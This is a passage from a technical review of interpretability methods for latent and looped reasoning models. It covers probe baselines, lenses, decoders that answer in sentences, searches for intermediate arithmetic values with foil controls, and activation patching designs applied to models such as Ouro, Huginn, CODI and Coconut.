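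A baseline also has to control for the shortcut a probe is likely to take. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained probes on a language model's hidden states to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. At layer 32 of 41 they were 100% accurate, and a permutation test, which compares accuracy on the real labels with accuracy on thousands of random reshufflings, gave p < 0.0002. But differences in task format explained the entire result. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both format and reasoning, so the test can't show which one the probes detected.

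The loop number is a likely shortcut for probes on looped models. If most late states already contain the correct answer, a probe that predicts whether a state contains it can score well by recognising late loops. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with the same problem in written reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state will succeed, and patches from earlier positions succeed more often. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, so that only the position can help. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a success above a failure, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent test for looped models would shuffle labels within each loop.

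### What probes recover that Ouro doesn't say

Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, compared probes with Ouro's verbal judgments. They asked the model whether an answer to a mathematics problem was correct, or whether a response to a user was safe. For each task they trained linear probes on 16,000 labelled examples, using the layer at 80% of the model's depth. They ran both sizes of Ouro, and the versions tuned for reasoning, with one to eight loops.

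The gap between the probes and the verbal judgments narrowed as the number of loops grew, partly because the judgments improved and partly because the states became less readable, which slowly lowered probe accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that looping doesn't simply help the model express what its states already contain. Ouro was trained with four loops, so the results for five to eight may partly reflect running it with more loops than it was trained to use.

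They treat a probe's advantage as a sign of internal knowledge that the model fails to put into words, but the comparison is uneven because the probe learns from 16,000 labels while Ouro gets only a prompt. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the mathematics answers, so a probe could also learn features of that model's mistakes, such as their length or wording. A classifier trained on the text alone would show how much of the advantage depends on Ouro's states.

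Their formal argument also makes a gap less surprising. A probe on the last layer could in principle learn the same mapping the model uses to turn its state into a judgment, so the best possible probe can never do worse than the best verbal judgment, whatever information the model contains.

### Tuned lenses on CODI

Tuned lenses fitted to CODI's Llama version show how much the fitting data can affect a readout. In one test problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then each member recruits 2 more. The logit lens returned 8 and 16, the correct intermediate values, from the latent tokens. A tuned lens fitted to ordinary text positions also returned 10, which the test counted as the final answer. The correct total is 24, so 10 can be the model's answer only if the model got the problem wrong. The lens could also have produced 10 by adding 8 and 2 from a state that held both numbers.

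The results depended on which latent tokens the lens was fitted to. A lens fitted to latent tokens 1, 3 and 5 returned the 10, but it also returned numbers at the position before latent reasoning began. A lens fitted to only tokens 3 and 5 did not return the 10, and one fitted to tokens 2, 4 and 6 returned mostly words and line breaks. Each problem provides only six latent tokens, so overfitting is a likely cause.

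The result also depended on the method of counting. With the lens fitted to text, the answer was the top token at latent tokens 1, 3 and 5, but when the top several tokens were counted, it appeared most often at 2 and 4. A probe that separated final answers from intermediate values responded most strongly at 3 and 5. In its training data, however, intermediate values outnumbered final answers by about four to one, so a probe that always chose "intermediate" would be about 80% accurate.

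*Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* reports that the third and fifth latent tokens hold the two intermediate values of three-step problems, and supports this with both patching and the logit lens. This is better evidence that latent tokens have different roles than any of the tuned-lens results, which are inconsistent about where the answer is.

### Jacobian lenses on Ouro: punctuation or "Italy"

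To use a Jacobian lens on a looped model, an investigator must choose which later state to target. Wang and Reid gave Ouro the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". They first targeted the model's final state, the usual choice for an ordinary transformer. In loops 1 to 3 the lens returned punctuation, and an investigator could easily have concluded that three of the four loops had nothing to do with the riddle.

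They then changed only the target of the lens, fitting a separate lens for the end of each loop, where training had made the states readable. In the middle layers of loop 1, that loop's lens returned "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". From loop 2 on, the lenses returned "Italy".

Wang and Reid attribute this to how Ouro's loops connect. Each loop ends by converting its results into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop converts them back with a nonlinear transformation that an average linear map can't reproduce. To test this, they confirmed that the states in the middle of loops 2 and 3 both contain "Italy", then mapped the loop-2 states to loop 3. After the mapping, the "Italy" component had about a tenth of its strength in the real loop-3 state and no longer stood out from control concepts. The state as a whole kept 27 to 46% of its magnitude.

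General measures of lens quality would not have revealed this failure. The cosine similarity between the mapped and real states was 0.31 to 0.45 across Ouro's loop boundary. It was only 0.19 for a lens spanning 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, yet that mapping preserved "Italy". A better check is to test whether the mapping preserves a concept that both states are known to contain.

A second version of the riddle, which asks about the currency before 2002, gives some evidence that the lens didn't just supply "Italy" from the words about a boot-shaped country. Ouro correctly answered with the Italian lira. Across its loops, the number of places where the lens found "Italy" rose from 177 to 390, while "euro" peaked at 259 in loop 2 and then fell to 188. Huginn wrongly answered with the euro, and its lenses found Italy and related words in only five places across 67 layers. If the wording of the question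 were enough to produce "Italy", it should have appeared in Huginn too. This isn't a perfect control because the models have different lenses. Showing that Ouro uses "Italy" to reach its answer also requires changing the state along the lens direction.

### Lens range and target spacing on Huginn

On Huginn, a Jacobian lens works only within about two loops of its target. Wang and Reid ran the model for 16 loops on a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi. A lens aimed at loop 4 ranked "Tokyo" first at around loops 2 and 3, one aimed at loop 8 at around loop 7, one aimed at loop 12 at around loops 10 and 11, and one aimed at the end of the run at around loops 14 and 15. Someone using only the last lens would have concluded that the answer appeared about twelve loops later than it did.

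Together, the lenses show that "Tokyo" is readable early and stays readable, but Huginn seems to keep recomputing its answer from the input rather than storing it. When Wang and Reid cut off the repeated input from loop 8 on, the median rank of the answers they were tracking worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and then to about 40,000, which is roughly chance.

The limited range also creates an artefact when the lens targets are unevenly spaced. Wang and Reid counted how often words related to a conversation about the largest land animal appeared among a lens's top eight tokens. With four lenses covering the whole run, the count rose steadily because later states were on average closer to a lens target than earlier ones. This rise could be mistaken for Huginn accumulating content from loop to loop. When they added twelve lenses so that every loop had its own target, the total rose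 from 638 to 1,622, and the number of layers with a count of zero fell from 32 to none. The count then stayed between 86 and 108 per loop through the middle of the run instead of rising steadily.

Investigators should therefore keep the distance from state to target constant before interpreting a trend across loops. They may not need to fit new lenses for every loop. Because Huginn repeats the same four layers, one loop's lenses may work for all the others, provided that each is used at the right distance. The lenses for loops 8 and 12 had a cosine similarity of 0.9991 when compared at the same distance from their targets, but only 0.43 when the distances differed by one loop.

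### Recording errors

Errors can arise before decoding, when the hidden states are recorded. Researchers usually record them with a hook, a function that saves a layer's output whenever the layer runs. In a looped model, a standard hook overwrites its earlier record at every loop. On Ouro, hooks on all 48 layers would keep only the 48 states from loop 4, out of 192, and an investigator who mistook them for loop 1 states would see no error message. Wang and Reid avoided this by giving every run of every layer its own record.

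They describe three further errors that raise no warning:

- Huginn's code runs some loops with gradient tracking and some without. Passing it a single loop count puts all of them in the part without tracking, so every Jacobian comes out as exactly zero.
- Without a fixed seed for Huginn's starting noise, an average over runs mixes different computations.
- Gradient checkpointing, a way to save memory, runs layers again during the backward pass. This triggers the hooks again and throws off the loop count.

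A few quick tests catch all of these. The same layer should give a different state in each loop, the last recorded state should reproduce the model's output exactly, and two runs with the same seed should match bit for bit. For a Jacobian lens, the derivative should also be nonzero at every loop.

### Decoders that answer in sentences

Some decoders return a description instead of a token or label. A second language model, often a copy of the first, receives the hidden state and answers a question about it, such as "What is the name of the city?" Patchscopes inserts the state into an unmodified model, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the second model to answer questions about hidden states. The second model in LOTUS-aux, which wrote out reasoning steps from latent positions, is also such a decoder.

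The describing model may answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether such descriptions contain anything that the input text would not have revealed. They asked for facts such as a country's currency. As a baseline, they gave the describing model the text and no hidden state. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 64% from the text alone, 64% with LIT and 38% with Patchscopes. With a Ministral model of the same size, the scores were 68%, 61% and 27%. LIT beat the baseline on some kinds of question, including which sport an athlete plays (84% against 76% with Llama), so the hidden states may sometimes help.

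Li and colleagues examined how the describing model could succeed without learning anything about the other model's knowledge. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states, then gave Llama the reconstructed text and the question. Llama matched LIT on most of the tasks. A describing model could produce its description of a looped model's state in the same way. If asked for the product in (2×3)+1, it could recover "2×3" from the state and do the multiplication itself.

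In their strongest experiments, Li and colleagues trained the model under study on biographies of invented people, which gave each person a country, a favourite food and other attributes. When the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, although the model under study had learned the shuffled facts. When the names and attributes were entirely made up, both methods scored zero. The describing model seems to have been guessing from the names.

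The researchers then taught the made-up facts to the describing model. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT scored 24% when the model under study had also learned the facts and 27% when it had never seen them. Patchscopes scored 35% and 37%. Some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but guessing can't explain why teaching the facts to the model under study didn't raise either score.

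All these tests used ordinary transformers with about 8 billion parameters. For future evaluations, Li and colleagues suggest inputs on which the two models give different answers. For a looped model, such an input could be a problem it gets wrong. Suppose it answers 9 to (2×3)+1, and the describing model returns 8 as the product. The 8 must come from the looped model's state, because the describing model would have answered 6 from the text. If the describing model returns 6, it may have done the multiplication itself without using the state.

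## Comparing decoded values with the steps of the task

A decoder returns many values, even if it does no computation of its own. To interpret them, an investigator has to compare them with the values the task should produce and estimate how often unrelated values would match just as well.

### Choosing a task

An intermediate value is useful if the investigator can calculate it for every problem, it differs from the answer and from the numbers in the prompt, and the answer depends on it. The 6 in (2×3)+1 meets these conditions. In (2×3)+0, a decoded 6 might be an early answer, and in (1×3)+4, a decoded 3 might be a copy from the prompt. In (2×3)×0, the answer is 0 whatever the product is, so a model can answer correctly without calculating the product.

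The correct answer depends on an intermediate value if changing that value, with the later steps held fixed, changes the answer. This test only shows what the task requires, because a model may still reach the answer in another way.

Word problems rarely meet these conditions without filtering. Dilgren and Wiegreffe began with the 1,319 test problems of GSM8k-Aug and kept 1,194 whose reference solution ends in the correct answer. For their stricter method, they kept only the 460 in which no number occurs twice and every number is a single token. If a problem contains two 5s, an investigator can't tell which one a decoded 5 represents. The logit lens also returns one token at a time, so it can't return a number that the model splits into several tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe left out the logic puzzles, where the models hardly needed their latent tokens. These puzzles are also hard to use because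 many of their steps have the same result, "true" or "false".

### Searching for a whole solution

In one GSM8k-Aug problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes over each crossword and 5 minutes over each sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The reference solution is 10×3 = 30, 5×8 = 40 and 30+40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a backtracking search that checks whether a model's latent tokens contain all of these steps:

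1. Apply the logit lens at every latent position and keep the ten highest-scoring tokens.
2. Check that 70 is among the top ten at the position where the model gives its answer.
3. Look for 30 and 40 in the lists at earlier positions.
4. Look for 10 and 3 somewhere before the 30, and for 5 and 8 somewhere before the 40.

The search ignores operators such as + and ×, because they rarely appear in the lists. A looser version also accepts operands from the question, so 10, 3, 5 and 8 don't have to appear in the latent tokens. With Coconut on GPT-2, even the strict search succeeded on Carmen's problem. The top token was 30 at the second position and 40 at the fifth, counting from the marker that opens latent mode.

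For the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the strict search found the reference solution 54% of the time. Problems in the data have a median of five valid solutions, and accepting any of them raised the figure to 65%. A looser search that also accepted operands from the question raised it to 93%. For Coconut on Llama and both CODI models, the rate was 65 to 71% with the question's numbers but only 8 to 17% without them, because their latent tokens generally hold results, not operands. When the models answered incorrectly, the looser search found a valid solution 24 to 36% of the time.

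Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that these models probably solve simple arithmetic problems by calculating intermediate results and combining them. They acknowledge that they have evidence that the intermediate results are present, but not that the models use them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, attributes this limit to the logit lens in general.

The contrast between correct and incorrect answers is also weaker than it looks, because the search can start only if the correct answer is in the top ten at the answer position. This condition always holds when the model is right, but for Coconut on GPT-2 it held for only 46.5% of the wrong answers. If the 36% success rate covers all the wrong answers, the search succeeded in about 77% of the cases where it could start, compared with 93% for correct answers. For CODI on GPT-2, the same calculation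 gives 48% for wrong answers, compared with 71% for correct ones. A difference remains, but much of the original gap came from the starting condition.

A model can answer a problem incorrectly even when the search finds the reference solution in its latent tokens. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much Bailey had at the start. The reference solution is 5×8 = 40 and 100−40 = 60. Coconut answered 140, so it seems to have added the 40 instead of subtracting it. The search still counted the reference solution as found, because 40 was the top token at an early position and 60 was sixth at the answer position. Both solutions use the 40 and differ only in whether they add or subtract it, which the search doesn't check.

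The success rate also falls as solutions get longer. With the question's numbers allowed, it falls from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step problems with Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% with CODI. The five-step figures are based on only 13 and 20 problems. The high two-step figures also need caution, because the search usually has to find only one intermediate number in those problems. Two-step problems make up nearly half of the problems that Coconut answered correctly.

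### Chance matches and foils

A number can easily turn up by chance. Suppose that 50 numbers are plausible for a problem, and that ten of them appear at random at each of six latent positions. A given number then has a 10/50, or 0.2, chance of appearing at any one position. If the positions are independent, the chance that it is missing from all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so it has about a 74% chance of appearing at least once, even if the model never calculated it.

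Requiring two numbers in a particular order is a stronger test. Under the same assumptions, two given numbers both appear somewhere about 54% of the time, but the first appears at an earlier position than the second only 34% of the time. Accepting several solutions weakens the test again. If a search accepts any of five unrelated pairs, at least one pair appears in the right order about 88% of the time.

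Real positions aren't independent. If all six lists were identical, a given number would appear in them 20% of the time rather than 74%. The numbers aren't equally likely either, because values from the question and values close to the correct ones turn up more often than others. No simple formula gives the true chance rate, so investigators have to measure it with foil traces, which are wrong solutions that they search for in the same lists, by the same rules and with the same number of attempts.

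Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for five foils, which were solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. The search found at least one of the five only 2 to 8% of the time. The rate for a single foil was about 1% in an earlier workshop version of the study, which covers only the GPT-2 models. Using five foils is reasonable because the search also gets several attempts at a real solution. The low rates show that the top-ten lists rarely contain arbitrary solutions, so this kind of chance match can't explain success rates of 65 to 93%.

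But solutions to other problems are easy foils, since they mostly involve numbers unrelated to the question. If the search treats them like real solutions, most fail immediately because their final answer isn't in the list at the answer position. As with LOTUS, wrong combinations of the question's own numbers would make harder foils.

In Carmen's problem, the wrong products 10×8 = 80 and 5×3 = 15 pair the minutes for one kind of puzzle with the count for the other. In the full top-ten lists that Dilgren and Wiegreffe print for this problem, 15 appears at the first position and 80 at the fourth. Their sum, 95, isn't in the list at the answer position, so this calculation fails at the last step. However, another wrong calculation, 10×8 = 80 followed by 80−10 = 70, would pass the looser search because it uses only the question's numbers, its intermediate value appears in the lists, and it ends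 in the right answer.

The values from the real solution still rank higher. Both 30 and 40 come first in their lists, while 80 is fourth in its list and 15 is seventh. Investigators should therefore report each value's rank as well as whether it appears, and include foils that use the question's numbers and reach the model's answer.

The success rates that Dilgren and Wiegreffe report could be too high or too low. They describe the rates as a lower bound because the search misses some valid solutions. For example, it can fail on percentages, when the reference solution writes 30% as 30/100 and the model's latent tokens contain only 30. But wrong calculations can also match by chance, and the search accepts the first non-zero number token as a stand-in for a longer number, so a 5 counts as 0.5.

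### Verifying a step by changing the prompt

The backtracking search needs a reference solution, so it can't show what a model did when it followed unexpected steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method, forward chaining, for these cases. They assume that the highest-ranked whole number at a latent position is the result of a step. They then list the calculations that could produce that number from earlier results, numbers decoded at a nearby earlier position, and numbers in the question. To choose among these calculations, they change a number in the prompt and check whether the decoded result changes as it should under each one.

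In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the question asks for that total. When CODI on Llama solved this problem, the top number at the third position was 17. Two calculations could explain it, 22−5 and 5+22−10:

| Change to the prompt | 22−5 becomes | 5+22−10 becomes | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
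| 5 to 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 to 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The first change can't distinguish the two calculations, but the other two rule out 5+22−10. The method tests each candidate three times, each time changing a number that the candidate uses. The third test of 22−5 changed 22 to 21, and the decoded number became 16, as predicted. After verifying the individual steps, the method works backwards from the model's answer to join them into a solution. For Ali's medals, it recovered 22−5 = 17, 22+17 = 39 and 39×10 = 390.

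On the 460 filtered problems, the method found a verified solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when each step had to pass one of three tests. The rate fell to 84% for two tests and 67% for all three. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower. CODI's rates changed little with the size of the base model, but Coconut's fell by as much as 49 points on Llama.

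The 93% figure is too high, because 5+22−10 also passes one test out of three. The method keeps trying candidates until one passes, so a wrong candidate is more likely to pass by luck at a position with many possible calculations. Requiring a candidate to pass all three tests reduces this risk but rejects some real steps. For example, when Izzy's 5 is changed to 6, the correct answer to the medals problem is 380, but CODI answered 400. A test of the last step on that prompt would fail even if the model always multiplies by 10.

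Prompt changes provide better evidence than the backtracking search. If a lens returned 17 only because it favours certain numbers, its output wouldn't track the changes to Ali's and Izzy's medals. But changing a number in the prompt changes every state that depends on it, so the test can't isolate the effect of the decoded state. If CODI calculated 17 as a by-product and never used it again, the 17 would still pass all three tests. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore don't claim that the model uses the verified steps. They also warn that the method may work well because Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, and may work less well on models that learned latent reasoning some other way.

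### When CODI stops working step by step

Synthetic tasks let investigators control the number of steps and calculate every intermediate value. The chained arithmetic in Liang and Pan's study of CODI can have any number of steps. After s₁ = x₁, each step follows the same rule, where mod 50 means the remainder after division by 50:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

A problem with n of these steps, or hops, ends in the answer sₙ₊₁. A two-hop problem has one intermediate value, s₂, which is readable at all six latent tokens. To find out where the model used s₂, Liang and Pan replaced the state at one latent token with the state from a problem that had a different s₂ and the same last input. The model switched to the other problem's answer 80% of the time when they replaced the state at the first latent token, but only 0.5% of the time when they replaced it at the fifth, even though s₂ was still readable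 there.

In three-hop problems, s₂ became readable early in the latent tokens, and s₃ was most readable at the marker that ends latent mode. This order is expected of a model that works through the steps. It appeared in most training runs, but in some only s₃ was readable.

On problems with four or more hops, up to the maximum of 31 they tested, Liang and Pan could no longer decode the full sequence of intermediate values. They could usually decode only the last one or two. In a five-hop problem, for example, they could read s₄ in the early latent tokens and s₅ in the late ones, but found no sign of s₂ or s₃. The final input passed directly from the prompt to the answer position.

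A shortage of latent tokens doesn't seem to be the cause. On 31-hop problems, Liang and Pan varied the number of latent tokens from 1 to 20 and the number of layers from 2 to 7, and the pattern stayed mostly the same. The training objective mattered more. When they removed both the teacher's written solutions and the loss that aligns the student with the teacher, even the late intermediate values could no longer be read reliably. When they removed only the alignment loss, those values stayed readable.

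### Intermediate values that a model can do without

A model can also skip a reference step because it solves the problem in another valid way. In one GSM8k-Aug word problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The reference solution finds Monic's 36, adds Bo's 40 to get 76, then finds Rani's 46 and adds it to reach the total of 122. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found 36, 46 and 122 in Coconut's latent tokens, but no 76. The model seems to have added 36, 46 and 40 in a single step. The search marked its solution as missing because every known solution included the 76.

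In chained arithmetic, a model may not even need the information in an earlier value. Suppose that the current value is s and the next two multipliers are 10 and 5. The two steps give:

- s → 10s + 1
- 10s + 1 → 5(10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6

Modulo 50, the term 50s is always zero, so the result is 6 for any s. A model that uses this fact can discard s and continue from 6. It can also skip the value between the two steps, which must be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, since all five lead to 6. Modulo 11, 50 leaves a remainder of 6, so the result is 6s + 6. This gives 6 when s is 0, 1 when s is 1 and 7 when s is 2. Each of the eleven possible values of s leads to a different result, so the model has to preserve the information about s in some form.

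Liang and Pan call a task compressible if its steps can merge different values in this way. Multiplying by x merges values in groups of size gcd(x, m), the greatest common divisor of x and the modulus m. If m is prime and x isn't zero, the groups have size one and nothing merges. They trained small models on inputs of up to 32 numbers and measured accuracy across all lengths:

| Modulus | Factors | CODI | Written reasoning |
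|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | prime | 8.7% | 100% |
| 43 | prime | 8.6% | 28.7% |
| 47 | prime | 8.3% | 90.9% |
| 46 | 2 × 23 | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| 49 | 7 × 7 | 20.0% | 100% |
| 50 | 2 × 5 × 5 | 44.0% | 100% |
| 48 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 | 91.1% | 100% |

CODI did badly at all three prime moduli. If every length was equally common, a model that solved only the two shortest lengths and guessed on the rest would score about 8.5%, almost exactly what CODI scored. With modulus 41, even the last intermediate value was no longer readable in the latent tokens. CODI also failed to solve the task there, so the missing steps aren't evidence that it found a different solution.

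The table also suggests that scores depend on how quickly the steps erase information, not just on whether the modulus is prime. Modulo 46, even multipliers merge values in pairs, but only the multiplier 23 can erase the rest. The task is therefore nearly as hard as one with the prime modulus 23, which would explain CODI's low score. Modulo 48, common multipliers such as 6 and 12 erase information much faster.

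To check whether this was specific to modular arithmetic, Liang and Pan built a second task from eight fixed lookup tables, each mapping 50 possible values to new ones. They varied the share of tables that merge values, meaning that they map different values to the same one. At five hops, CODI's latent tokens contained the full sequence of steps when every table merged values, mainly the late steps when some did, and no clear sequence when none did. With up to four hops, the sequence was readable even when no table merged values. The number of hops at which step-by-step reasoning fails therefore depends on the task.

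### Looped models that succeed without the reference steps

When CODI fails on the harder tasks, a missing step may only mean that the model didn't solve the problem. *Beyond the Training Horizon*, published in September 2026, reduces this problem by studying small looped models that answer correctly on problems longer than any in their training. It compares two designs, both trained with a loss only on the final answer. MR-Loop runs one loop for each input token and adds the input again in every loop. DR-Loop receives the input once, and its loop count doesn't depend on the length of the problem.

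On chained arithmetic, MR-Loop solved longer problems with modulus 11 and with all five composite moduli tested (25, 30, 35, 40 and 50), but failed with 19 and 29. With modulus 11, the logit lens returned the correct intermediate value 95 to 98% of the time from the third loop to the last. With modulus 50, the early reference values were only weakly readable, and the correct values became clear mainly near the end. An investigator who required every reference step to be readable would have accepted the modulus 11 model's reasoning and rejected the modulus 50 model's, although both solved the task.

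DR-Loop failed on longer problems with all three prime moduli and with modulus 50, but succeeded with the other four composite moduli. Even where it succeeded, many intermediate values were weakly readable or couldn't be recovered. The same happened on some versions of the lookup-table task.

Compressibility helps explain these results, but it allows a model to drop information without requiring it to. Some models in *Beyond the Training Horizon* learned nearly complete sequences on compressible tasks. Compressibility also can't fully explain why CODI's early values disappear at four hops. If the multipliers are drawn uniformly from 1 to 49, the three steps after s₂ erase it completely in only about 11% of four-hop problems. In the rest, the answer still depends on s₂ to some extent, so a model that answers reliably must keep some information about s₂ or the inputs that determine it.

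That information may be coarser than the reference value. If the next multiplier is 10, for example, the model needs only the remainder of s after division by 5, because 10 × s equals 20 modulo 50 for s = 2, 7, 12 and so on. No token in the vocabulary means "any number that leaves a remainder of 2", so the logit lens might spread its probability over ten numbers or return something unrelated. A probe for the exact value of s would also do badly, but a probe for the remainder could succeed.

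Even when later steps erase no information, a value may be readable for only part of the run. The researchers trained two DR-Loop models to follow chains of relations between 100 entities, where no relation leads from two entities to the same one. The first model learned 8 relations and the second learned 12. After 15 loops, the logit lens gave the correct intermediate entities an average probability of 0.909 in the first model and 0.067 in the second. But the second model answered 95.3% of questions correctly, compared with 82.8% for the first, and its late intermediate entities had been clearly readable in earlier loops. Swapping states in models of this kind also changed later results, so the intermediate entities mattered.

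A reference step such as 76 may be missing only because the model never needed to calculate it. Investigators should therefore check the earlier loops and work out what the remaining steps require. If the answer depends only on a remainder, they should search for that remainder, using the other possible remainders as foils. If another order of operations gives the same answer, as with Rani's crabs, they should also search for the intermediate values of that order.

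## Changing a decoded state and predicting the new answer

To test whether a model uses a decoded value, an investigator has to change the state that holds it without changing the prompt. The usual method is patching, which copies a state from one run of the model (the donor) into another (the base) and lets the model continue. The investigator should predict the new answer before patching, because merely damaging the state would rarely produce that particular number.

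### Designing a patch

Suppose a decoder returns 6 from the state after loop 2 when a model works out (2×3)+1. This is the base problem, with the answer 7. The donor is (2×4)+5, with the answer 13. The investigator saves the donor's state after loop 2, writes it over the base state at the same token, layer and loop, and runs the remaining loops. The new answer depends on what the donor's state carried:

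- 9 if it carried the product, because the model adds its own 1 to the donor's 8.
- 13 if it carried the finished answer, or both the 8 and the 5.
- 11 if it carried only the number to add, because 6+5 = 11.
- 7 if the model ignored the state or recomputed the original value from the prompt.

Any other answer suggests that the patch disrupted the model. A donor such as (2×4)+1 would weaken the test because its own answer is 9, so the result would be the same whether the model reused the product or copied the donor's answer.

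The same base problem needs several control edits:

| Edit to the run on (2×3)+1 | Expected answer if the state carries the product |
|---|---|
| State from (2×4)+5 | 9 |
| State from (1×6)+5, which has the same product | 7 |
| The run's own state, copied back | 7 |
| Random change of equal size | 9 no more often than without an edit |

The donor with the same product is the most informative control. Its operands, number to add and answer all differ from the base's, so if patching in its state changes the 7, the patch is transferring something besides the product or damaging the state. If copying the base state back changes anything, the code has a bug. For a base state h and a donor state h′, the random edit is h + ‖h′ − h‖u, where u is a random unit vector. It measures how often a change of that size produces a 9 by chance.

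An investigator needs many pairs of problems, and should report how often the model gives the predicted answer, the base's answer, the donor's answer and anything else. Pairs in which any two of the first three answers are the same are useless. So are base problems that the model gets wrong without an edit, because the prediction assumes that the model can complete the last step. It is also best to choose which token, layer and loop to edit on one set of problems and measure success on another, because the state that performs best among many will have done so partly by luck.

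### Intermediate values in CODI

An experiment close to this design is part of the evidence that CODI's third and fifth latent tokens hold the intermediate values of three-step problems. The researchers filled each of 20 word-problem templates with ten sets of numbers. One template gives the recruiting problem, with the intermediate values 8 and 16 and the answer 24.

The researchers overwrote one latent token at a time with a vector averaged over other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate values as the base problem. It fell when the values differed, but only at the third and fifth latent tokens. Since using an averaged vector did no harm by itself, the different values must have caused the drop.

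They then tested whether they could predict the new answer. They replaced the fifth latent token with its average over donor problems that shared a different second value, and counted how often the model gave the answer that this value implied. If 20 replaces 16, the answer should change from 24 to 28. Problems with the same second value can have different final answers, so averaging also dilutes any finished answer that the donor tokens might have held. The model almost never gave the predicted answer without a replacement. It gave that answer much more often after the replacement, and more often than after a random one, but still not very often. The researchers note that the prompt still supported the original answer.

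To weaken the prompt's influence, they averaged its internal states over 50 versions of each template, which removed the specific numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Putting the original latent tokens back raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact model. Averaged latent tokens with the same intermediate values worked just as well, while those with different values restored no accuracy. This is good evidence that CODI uses these values. The gap between 20% and 55% suggests that it also gets information from the prompt without going through the latent tokens, though some templates may just need a number from the prompt for the last step.

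*Scratchpad Thinking*, a separate study of CODI that also used patching, describes a cycle in which even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps operate on them. That seems to contradict the finding about the third and fifth latent tokens, unless the count starts at zero, which would make those tokens steps 2 and 4. Comparing positions across studies of CODI therefore requires checking how each study numbers them.

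Liang and Pan patched their small CODI model in the opposite direction, to repair an answer rather than change it. In their two-hop problems, where s₂ depends on x₁ and x₂ but not on x₃, they changed one input so that the model answered wrongly, then copied in single states from the original run:

| Position of the restored state | Answers repaired after changing x₂ | Answers repaired after changing x₃ |
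|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens latent mode | up to 100% | not given |
| First latent token | about 80% | 0% |
| Second latent token | about 70% in earlier layers | 0% |
| Later latent tokens | 0% | 0% |
| Answer position | not given | up to 100% |

The right-hand column resolves an ambiguity in their state swaps, which worked 80% of the time at the first latent token. The donor and base in those swaps had the same x₃, so the result would have been the same whether the model reused the donor's s₂ or copied its answer. If the latent tokens had held a finished answer that the model used, restoring them should also have repaired the runs with a changed x₃. Restoring them repaired none of those runs, so the swaps must have worked by transferring s₂.

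In another experiment, Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to any latent token or to the markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. Reopening the connection to any one of the first four latent tokens restored most of the accuracy. The third and fourth tokens can therefore supply s₂, even though patching either of them had no effect. The simplest explanation is that the model keeps several copies of s₂. After a patch to only the third token, the answer position can still read the first two, whereas a patch at the opening marker affects every copy that follows.

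### Transplanting all the latent tokens

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, transplanted the whole sequence of six latent tokens from one problem into another. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, larger than those in most of this research, and conclude that the latent tokens carry reasoning plans that transfer between problems. They also tried removing the tokens and nudging an early one towards the correct answer:

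| Edit | Answers changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent tokens | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Rotate an early token towards an answer-supporting vector | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early token one gradient step towards the correct answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Transplant another problem's latent tokens | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Transplant another problem's written reasoning | 95.0% | −4.51 |

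The latent transplant changed only one answer in 40, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it transfers a plan. Chang and colleagues rely on a directional score that they don't define, which is 48.3% for latent tokens and 30.0% for written reasoning. If it is the share of changed answers that match the donor's, then transplanting latent tokens produced the donor's answer in about 1.2% of cases, and transplanting written reasoning did so in 28.5%. If it is the share of cases in which the donor's answer became more likely, 48.3% is slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

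Replacing the latent tokens with those from another problem also did less harm than removing them. If the tokens held intermediate results that the model used, another problem's results should have been at least as harmful as having none. The tokens may instead supply something that all the problems share, such as a familiar format before the answer.

The gradient edit had the largest effect among the latent edits, but it is weak evidence about what the vector encodes. It uses the correct answer to calculate which small change to the vector makes that answer more likely. Such a change exists for almost any vector that influences the output, whatever that vector encodes. Chang and colleagues don't report results for a random edit of equal size, and they don't predict a new answer from a changed intermediate value.

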